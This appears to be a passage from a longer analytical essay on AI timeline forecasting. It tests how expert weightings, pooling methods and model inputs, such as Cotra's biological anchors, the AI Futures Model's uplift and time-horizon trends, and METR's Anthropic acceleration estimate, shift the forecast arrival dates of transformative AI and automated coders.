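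## How far do the weights move the date?

It helps to check whether giving a compute model a weight of 0.5 or 0.7 would change the forecast before arguing about which is right. Sometimes the choice hardly matters, because the sources agree or some other input has a much larger effect. In other cases, a small change in one weight moves the median date by decades.

The simplest check is to change one weight and keep the others in proportion. In a linear pool, giving an extra share Δw to a source with probability p changes the pooled probability by

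change = Δw × (p − q)

where q is the weighted average of all the other sources. If a source roughly agrees with the rest, changing its weight does almost nothing.

When several people have chosen weights, a forecaster can also redo the calculation with each person's weights instead of the average. Sweeping one weight from zero to one gives the widest range it could produce. It is also possible to solve for the flip point, the weight at which a conclusion changes. For the conclusion that TAI is more likely than not by some date, that is

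flip point = (0.5 − q) / (p − q)

If the weight on a source at which the conclusion changes is below zero or above one, no possible weight on that source changes the conclusion. If it is within the range of weights that sensible people choose, the conclusion depends on whose weights we use.

### Eight people's weights on the same ten forecasts

The best published data for trying this out come from Epoch AI's 2023 review of timeline forecasts, which covered five models and five forecasts based on judgement. Eight staff members rated how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially right, and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI turned the ratings into weights and averaged them:

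| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Model pool (linear) | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
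| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Judgement pool (geometric mean of odds) | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

Three of the models don't use the details of current AI. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors treat AI research as a long run of failed attempts and estimate the chance that the next one succeeds. The phase transitions model is based on how many times the economy doubled between past shifts to much faster growth. The insights model relies on a guess at what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made. The whole brain emulation model instead estimates when it will be possible to scan a human brain and run it on a computer. The judgement-based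 forecasts include those from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records.

The ten forecasts don't all concern the same milestone, and some of the numbers are rough because Epoch AI filled gaps by fitting gamma curves to the probabilities each source had published. For Karnofsky, it used only his probabilities for 2060 and 2100. The fitted curve gives 24% by 2030, although he had said only that the chance by 2036 was more than 10%.

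These are the weights that each staff member gave the models. The last two columns are simple weighted sums of the probabilities in the first table:

| Staff member | Biological anchors | Semi-informative priors | Phase transitions | Insights | Brain emulation | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | 38% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 26% | 46% |
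| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 16% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 28% | 49% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 28% | 49% |

With the average weights, simple weighted sums give a 29% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 51% by 2100. The published pool, which combines the fitted curves, gives 27% and 54%.

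The same five models give a 41% chance of TAI by 2050 under one colleague's weights and 16% under another's. The published median of 2089 also poorly describes what the eight colleagues thought. Three colleagues' weights put the median in the 2060s or 2070s. By the simple sums, the weights of the other five put it after 2100, though only just in two cases.

Almost all of this comes from the weight on biological anchors. Raising that weight by 0.1 adds 3.6 percentage points to the 2050 probability, whereas moving 0.1 from semi-informative priors to phase transitions subtracts only 0.3 points, because those two models nearly agree. Raising the weight on biological anchors from zero to one increases the 2050 probability from 11% to 47%. This is still below 50%, so no choice of weights can put the model pool's median before 2050.

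The conclusion that TAI is more likely than not this century is much more sensitive to the weights. It reverses when the weight on biological anchors drops below about 0.48, just under the average of 0.50. Since the published pool is three points higher than the simple sum, the true threshold is probably nearer 0.43. Three of the eight gave biological anchors less weight than that.

A reader of Epoch AI's post on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether a linear average makes sense, because brain emulation is a separate path to TAI rather than a rival theory about the same path. That objection seems right. If the two paths were independent, and TAI arrived as soon as either succeeded, then biological anchors' 47% and brain emulation's 25% would combine to about 60% by 2050. A linear average can't produce that result because it can never exceed its highest input, which here is 47%.

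Epoch AI warns that its results depend on the weights and even more on the pooling method. This is true of the dates. Averaging the models' median dates would give 2102 at the earliest, partly because the insights model, with only 3% of the weight, has a median after 3000. For the probability by 2050, however, the weights seem to matter more. Taking the geometric mean of the models' odds gives 24% instead of 29%, a much smaller difference than the one between colleagues' weightings.

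The weights on the judgement-based forecasts varied a good deal too, but had little effect. Here the last column uses the geometric mean of odds:

| Staff member | Samotsvety | Metaculus | Cotra | Karnofsky | Researcher survey | TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 58% |
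| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 59% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 57% |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 57% |

The weight on Cotra's personal forecast ranges from 0.05 to 0.47, but her 60% probability by 2050 matches Samotsvety's and is close to Metaculus's 63%, so moving weight among these three changes the result little. The researcher survey gives the lowest probability of the five forecasts. It would need a weight of about 0.47 to lower the pooled probability to 50%, and nobody gave it more than 0.18.

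### Blending the models with the judgements

Epoch AI published the two pools separately and didn't combine them. Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that their medians are 44 years apart and asked how much weight each should get. A linear blend of the two published pools gives these results:

| Weight on models | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 | Approximate median |
|---|---|---|---|
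| 0 | 57% | 88% | 2045 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 80% | 2051 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 71% | 2064 |
| 0.75 | 35% | 63% | 2078 |
| 1 | 27% | 54% | 2089 |

The three middle dates assume that the curve rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, which probably makes them a few years too late. The median falls after 2050 once models get more than about 23% of the weight, since (0.57 − 0.50) / (0.57 − 0.27) ≈ 0.23. This threshold doesn't depend on the straight-line assumption.

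That flip point also depends on the weights inside each pool. It is 0.20 with staff member 5's weights throughout. With staff member 3's weights it rises to 0.48, because biological anchors dominates that person's model pool and is much closer to the judgement-based forecasts. Weighting the two pools equally therefore gives a median after 2050 in both cases, though only just with staff member 3's weights.

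The stated weights understate the influence of biological anchors. A reader of Epoch AI's post on LessWrong observed that Cotra and Karnofsky influence each other, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasters already take biological anchors into account. In an equal blend, the biological anchors model has a direct weight of 0.25, and Cotra's personal forecast, which she derived from the same model, adds about 0.09, before counting any influence on the other forecasters. The reader called this an echo chamber and gave much more weight to approaches such as semi-informative priors. But those models leave out most of the evidence about current AI, which makes them independent of it but is also a reason to give them less weight.

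### Moving weight between Cotra's anchors

The biological anchors forecast is itself a weighted mixture. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) describes each weight as the probability that an anchor gives roughly the right compute requirement, given 2020 methods. She gave the medium horizon the most weight, 0.30, because tasks that take hours or days seemed much more likely to be transformative than tasks that take seconds or minutes. The long horizon was her cautious default. She gave the lifetime anchor only 0.05, partly because machines need many more examples than people do, and partly because developers could already afford much of the compute range it covered. She reserved 0.10 for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

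Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, reran the model with his own weights and got much earlier dates. The table compares them, using the median compute requirements listed in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
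| Short horizon | 10³² | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| More than any anchor | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Published median date | | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

Hobbhahn changed other inputs at the same time, so the table doesn't show how much of the shift comes from the weights. A rough reconstruction can isolate their effect by treating each anchor as a bell curve around its median requirement, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. With Cotra's weights, half the probability then lies below about 10³⁵ FLOP. Her forecast reaches 50% in 2052, so 10³⁵ FLOP must be roughly the effective compute she expected developers to be able to afford that year.

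Repeating this step for her other published probabilities gives a path of affordable compute over time. They are 47% by 2050, 75% by about 2085 and, as *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports, 18% by 2036. New weights then give new dates:

| Change to Cotra's weights | Approximate median |
|---|---|
| No change | 2052 |
| Move 0.10 from long to short horizon | 2049 |
| Move 0.10 from short to long horizon | 2058 |
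| Move 0.10 from short horizon to evolution | 2061 |
| Move 0.10 from long horizon to evolution | 2055 |
| Put all the horizon weight (0.65) on short | 2043 |
| Put all the horizon weight (0.65) on long | 2072 |

These dates could easily be wrong by a few years, since the real anchors have different spreads and Cotra allowed more room for efficiency gains on some than on others. But the pattern makes sense, because a median moves most when weight crosses from one side of it to the other. Moving weight from the long horizon to evolution has a small effect because both anchors lie mostly above the median. Shifts towards later dates are larger than shifts towards earlier ones because Cotra expected compute to grow more slowly once spending reached its limit.

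Epoch AI's summary mistakenly swaps two of Cotra's weights, giving the short horizon 0.15 and the long horizon 0.20. The swapped weights would make the median about three years later.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and the last two rows of the table show that changing it moves the median by almost thirty years. She also thought someone could defend a 25% probability, rather than 10%, that every anchor is too low, which would move the median to the early 2060s. And she could see how someone might give only a one-in-three chance, instead of her 80%, that the long-horizon requirement or less compute would be enough. Giving the difference to the evolution anchor would put the median after 2100.

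If only the weights change, the same method gives a median of about 2049 with Hobbhahn's best-guess weights and about 2045 with his aggressive ones. The weights therefore account for roughly three of the 16 years between Cotra's date and Hobbhahn's best guess, and seven of the 20 years to his aggressive estimate. Most of the rest comes from faster algorithmic progress and from his assumption that TAI needs somewhat less computation per second than the brain, whereas Cotra assumed it needs ten times more.

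Astral Codex Ten's retrospective similarly found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a medium horizon, barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. In the reconstruction, giving that anchor all the weight except the 0.10 for "more than any anchor" also leaves the median at about 2052. The growth rate of effective compute mattered far more. In Cotra's model it grew about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

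One reader made a related argument in a review of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released her report. The reader thought it was a mistake to average her date with one from, say, a trend in economic growth, and that people should instead put their disagreements into her model, by changing its inputs or extending it, and use the date that comes out. This is good advice for anyone who accepts the framework, because they have to say what they disagree about. It is less useful to someone who doubts that compute determines the date at all, because changing the inputs doesn't let them express that doubt very well.

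### Weighting two growth rates

Kumar and Manning (2025) tested their own weights in a smaller example, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast how many AI models will exceed the training compute thresholds that governments use in regulation, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. The forecast needs a growth rate for the total compute used for AI, and they had two candidate rates. Historical data from 2017 to 2023 gave 6.3-fold a year, while a detailed projection by Romeo Dean for the *AI 2027* scenario gave 3.4-fold.

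They gave the projection three times as much weight because of the analysis behind it, which makes the growth rate 0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4, or about 4.1-fold. They call this choice subjective and report what happens with other weights. These are their median counts of models above each threshold by the end of 2028:

| Weight on historical growth | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
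|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 64 | 15 |
| 0.25 (baseline) | 165 | 81 | 27 |
| 0.33 | 178 | 87 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 195 | 101 | 41 |

(The caption for the first of these runs has the two weights the wrong way round.)

Raising the historical weight from 0.10 to 0.50 adds 30% to the number of models above the lowest threshold but nearly triples the number above the highest. Many models will pass 10²⁵ FLOP at either growth rate, but the number above 10²⁷ depends much more on how fast the largest training runs grow. A TAI forecast probably behaves more like the count at the highest threshold than at the lowest, because TAI requires far more compute than developers use today.

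For the lowest threshold, other uncertainties matter more than the weights. The baseline's 90% interval runs from 103 to 306 models. Changing only the assumed distribution for the largest model's share of each year's training compute lowers the median from 165 to 137. Raising the historical weight to 0.50 increases the median by about the same amount.

The test also omits an important choice between averaging the growth rates and averaging the increases in compute they produce. Four years at the average rate of 4.1-fold a year multiplies compute by about 290. If the historical rate instead has a 25% chance of continuing and the projection has a 75% chance of being right, the expected increase is about 490-fold, because compounding widens the gap between the two rates. Kumar and Manning add random variation to their average rate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the historical rate of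 6.3 is more than four standard deviations above 4.1. So although historical growth has a quarter of the weight, it almost never continues in their simulations.

### When the median jumps

The same checks work on current forecasts. Multiplying out the 2026 expert panel's answers gave roughly a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. If a compute model gives the same milestone a 90% chance by then, the flip point is (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), so the blended median reaches 2039 once the model gets about 43% of the weight. If the model gave 70%, it would need 60% of the weight.

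In this example the median moves fairly smoothly as the model's weight increases, because the panel's probability is spread over many decades and some of it is always near the median. With no weight on the model, the median is about 2057, which is the panel's overall median. If the model's curve stays at 90% after 2039, a weight of 0.1 gives 2054, 0.2 gives 2050, 0.3 gives 2046 and 0.4 gives 2041.

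Two confident sources that disagree behave very differently. Suppose the model's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of two years, and the survey's is centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of eight:

| Weight on the model | Median date | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2049 | 45% |
| 0.49 | 2043 | 49% |
| 0.51 | 2034 | 51% |
| 0.55 | 2033 | 55% |

Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 makes the median nine years earlier, even though the chance of arrival by 2035 rises by only two percentage points. Between 2034 and 2043 the blended curve is almost flat, because the model expects AGI to have arrived already and the survey expects it much later. A tiny rise in the curve therefore moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way. In general, a small change in weight moves the median by approximately

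years earlier = Δw × (difference between the sources' probabilities at the median) / (blended probability per year at the median)

The median jumps when the last quantity is close to zero. With equal weights, the median is 2036, though neither source forecasts that AGI will arrive that year.

A forecaster who published only the median would appear to have changed their mind dramatically after adjusting the weight by an amount too small for anyone to justify. The whole curve would barely change, reaching 10% in 2028 and 90% in about 2067 at a weight of either 0.49 or 0.51.

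## How does a current model blend several trends with its authors' judgement?

The AI Futures Model mixes trends with judgement at three points. Its authors guess many of the inputs, average the forecasts they get from three different trends, and then adjust the result by hand. They released the model in December 2025 and revised their forecasts in April, August and November 2026. These are their median dates for the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers:

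| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In November everyone in the group forecast that a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), would arrive in 2027. Since August the forecasts have assumed that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who blends them with a survey that allows for deliberate slowdowns should first move them somewhat later.

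### From effective compute to a date

The model starts with projections of the leading AI company's compute and staff. It then simulates the company's research, in which compute and staff produce better methods, and better methods raise effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the company's coding, which speeds up the research. The automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. The authors run the simulation many times, drawing the inputs from ranges they have chosen. The arrival curve shows the share of runs in which the automated coder has arrived by each year.

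In December 2025 the authors set the required level of effective compute by extrapolating time horizons. Suppose AI can complete eight-hour tasks and an automated coder must handle tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows tenfold a year, each doubling takes a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute. The requirement is then about 2.7 orders of magnitude above today's level, which the company would reach in 32 months. If effective compute grew half as fast (in orders of magnitude a year), it would take 64 months. Extending the time horizon trend by calendar date would miss this delay, as well as any speed-up from AI's own help with research.

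The forecast depends heavily on how much AI helps with research before it can do all the coding. With Lifland's median inputs, the group's previous model, built for *AI 2027*, gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone, while the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a lower estimate of AI's help, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. New parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments added about a year each. The authors changed their views more because of these corrections than because of new evidence about AI.

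In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that new measurements from METR had led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With four-month doublings, that change alone brings the date about six months closer.

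### Do time horizons grow faster than exponentially?

The time horizon grows exponentially if every doubling takes equally long, and superexponentially if each doubling is quicker than the last. Superexponential growth can raise the horizon steeply within a few years. Lifland finds it plausible for long tasks, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year projects might require few new skills, whereas going from one day to ten might require many.

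In 2025 a computational physicist went through the code of the *AI 2027* model and objected to its superexponential curve. Each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.5 months, so the doubling times form a geometric series:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the horizon is infinite, whatever it was at the start. The required horizon therefore hardly affects the date. Starting from the model's 15 minutes, and leaving out any speed-up from AI's help with research, the two curves give:

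| Required horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 58 months | 34 months |
| 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months |

Someone else tried a starting horizon of 15 billionths of a second, and the model's median for the superhuman coder was still 2035.

The physicist also fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The data were not enough to determine which was right, yet the original model used the 10% figure with no allowance for uncertainty.

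Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, including that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's results, and the group paid the critic $500. But he defended modelling effects with little data, because leaving them out would also distort the forecast. He called the model the "least bad" available. He added that without superexponential growth, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly lower but still above 10%.

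That is a reasonable defence of making the forecast, but the date is still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. In the December model, switching Kokotajlo's time horizon trend to an exponential one delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the four-month doubling time seen in recent models brought that date forward to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, finds a wider range: a single input, which controls whether successive doublings get easier or harder, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

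Time horizons also become more expensive to measure as they grow, because someone has to design longer tasks and pay people to attempt them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring them by 2027. METR still tests models, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

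### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the authors added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The authors enter the current uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates how capable an AI must be to do all the coding.

The other method extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The authors guess what revenue the company would have when it first has an automated coder, then find the corresponding capability level. They expect growth to slow soon, so they set the current rate at five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. At fivefold a year, a hundredfold rise takes almost three years instead of two.

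The AI Futures Project gave coding uplift the most weight when it combined the three methods in a linear pool. It explains that the level of uplift that corresponds to an automated coder is clearer than the time horizon or revenue that does. Uplift also seems to follow a simpler trend than time horizons do as effective compute grows, though time horizons are easier to measure. Revenue depends on many things besides coding ability, such as profit margins and the share of compute a company uses to serve customers.

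Kokotajlo's weights should have little effect on his median, because his three methods gave almost the same date. His inputs to each method matter much more.

### Working out the uplift forecast

The authors also published a simplified uplift model with only three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially. If today's uplift is U₀, an automated coder corresponds to U, and the extra speed doubles every T months, then

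months to an automated coder = T × log₂[(U − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. This gives an arrival date of May 2028 for the automated coder. The full model's median case uses a requirement of about 32x, which would add three to four months.

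Different starting values change the date considerably:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

Each of these starting values has some evidence behind it. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4x. Kokotajlo judged 2x to be a reasonable value between these, informed by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for research work as a whole. Starting from 1.2x instead of 2x adds about a year to the forecast.

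The growth rate is even less certain. Anthropic's surveys gave a speedup of 1.25x for a model released in September 2025 and 4x for Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. Taken literally, the speedup above 1x rose twelvefold, doubling every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland's and Greenblatt's impression that growth was slower.

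The authors are only partly right that exaggeration by employees would not distort the growth rate unless it increased over time. The method tracks uplift minus one, so the same percentage exaggeration distorts low readings more than high ones. If every answer were 20% too high, the true figures would be 1.04x and 3.3x, and uplift minus one would have grown almost 60-fold instead of twelvefold. The surveys also aren't strictly comparable, because the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a similar staff survey and noted how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

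### Do three matching dates add confidence?

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date "independently", and took this as some reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results in his head.

The methods are not fully independent, because they share projections of compute and staff and the same model of how AI speeds up research. Someone who thinks AI is advancing quickly will also tend to choose a high current uplift, a short required time horizon and a modest revenue threshold. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

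A reader had similarly suggested that the *AI 2027* model's authors tuned its inputs to fit their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to, but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts.

Suppose each method is typically off by two years. If the errors were independent, the average of the three dates would typically be off by 1.2 years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, which seems more realistic when one person chooses all the inputs, the average would typically be off by about 1.9 years, so the agreement between the dates would justify very little extra confidence.

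It does show that Kokotajlo's beliefs about time horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other, which has some value. If the revenue trend had pointed to 2040, he would have had to explain why. A better test would have different people set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's answers.

### Adjusting the result by hand

The authors still adjust the model's output to reach their own forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo stayed closest to it, but narrowed the range slightly because the three methods agreed. He also moved the date a month earlier because events were running at about 75% of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario, a pace that would put the automated coder in mid-2027. In December he had kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions.

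Lifland made his dates later, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model, moving his median for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He made a smaller allowance for the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, gave numbers for his adjustment. With his inputs, the model gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% because he thought the model was too confident overall. He also suspected that AI's poor reasoning about what is true, or its imperfect alignment with what users want, might hold back coding more than a lack of technical skill. He made this reduction despite having some reasons to expect earlier dates, including that the model's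 spending projections were out of date and that AI's research taste seemed better than expected.

Halstead's adjustment amounts to adding another source to the pool. Giving the model a weight of 0.8 and a more sceptical forecast a weight of 0.2 produces the same numbers if the sceptical forecast gives 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Other combinations would also work, such as a lower weight on a less sceptical forecast. Stating one would let readers ask where the sceptical forecast came from and whether its weight was reasonable. Lifland and colleagues put Halstead's final 10% date at January 2027 and his 90% date at January 2050.

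### A model with eight inputs

METR's simpler model, from February 2026, checks how much of this complexity is necessary. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and Kwa built it in about 15 hours. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and has two main equations:

growth in S = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = logistic function of v × log(C × S / E)

Here S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining work, so 99% automation makes their labour a hundred times as productive. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v determines how quickly f rises after that. The exponents α and ζ describe the returns to labour and compute, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

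Kwa deliberately made the pessimistic assumptions that automation never reaches 100% and that AI cannot compensate for slow human work on one task by doing more of another. Even so, the median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and it depends most on β and v. Kwa argues that any reasonable model will put a superhuman AI researcher before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it down. By a wall he means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend resources. A combined forecast has to give such a wall some probability, and the survey respondents who expect AGI much later presumably give it a lot.

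The 2032 date is closer to the AI Futures Project's forecasts than it looks. In Kwa's model, a 20-fold speed-up corresponds to 95% automation, which needs only about two-thirds as much growth in log effective compute as 99% automation. At the model's initial growth rate and the midpoints of its ranges, 95% automation would arrive about two years before 99%, or around 2030. In August, Lifland expected the automated coder at about the same time.

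This is useful evidence that the AI Futures Project's early dates don't come solely from the complexity of its model. But it doesn't test the judgements behind those dates, because Kwa adapted the AI Futures Model and calls his input ranges "basically educated guesses" based on other timeline models and asking around.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026 the group had better evidence about how much AI was speeding up research. METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, when progress was already fast by historical standards.

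Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

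Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

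Lifland and colleagues took the report to imply that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives roughly that figure, either 1.8 if one divides up the increase itself or 1.7 if one divides up its logarithm. Starting from the all-developer figure of 1.4 would give only about 1.3.

To speed up overall progress 1.7x, AI would have to make researchers much more than 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs compute. In Kwa's model, research output rises with labour to the power α, and his ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35. Raising output 1.7-fold would require researchers to become 4.6 times as productive even with α at 0.35, and 14 times as productive with α at 0.2. Yet in August, Kokotajlo had estimated coding uplift at only 2x. Either AI was contributing much more than he thought, perhaps by helping to choose experiments, or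 progress depends more on labour than Kwa assumed, or the 1.7x estimate is too high.

### Keeping only the simulations that match

An acceleration this large was unlikely under the August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026.

The group kept its model but discarded the simulations that did not match the new estimate. This reweights the inputs. Suppose 5% of the simulations have inputs that imply rapid automation, and half of these match, while only 1% of the other simulations do. About 3.5% of all simulations then remain, and the share with rapid-automation inputs rises from 5% to 72%. The filtering is Bayesian model averaging with each simulation treated as a separate model.

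The filtered model gave February 2027 as the median date for a SAR. In the median simulation that passed the filter, AI had matched a typical human researcher's taste by September 2026. When the group also required a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, the dates became later, because most of the simulations that passed the first filter had sped up even more steeply between May and November.

The group compared this with several simpler extrapolations:

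| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving AI | some time in 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | mid 2028 |

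The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For speed-up per index point, the July date is based on the assumption that AI provided no meaningful speed-up a year earlier, and the December date is based on employees' own reports. Davidson's date applies only if AI can keep accelerating its own improvement through better software alone.

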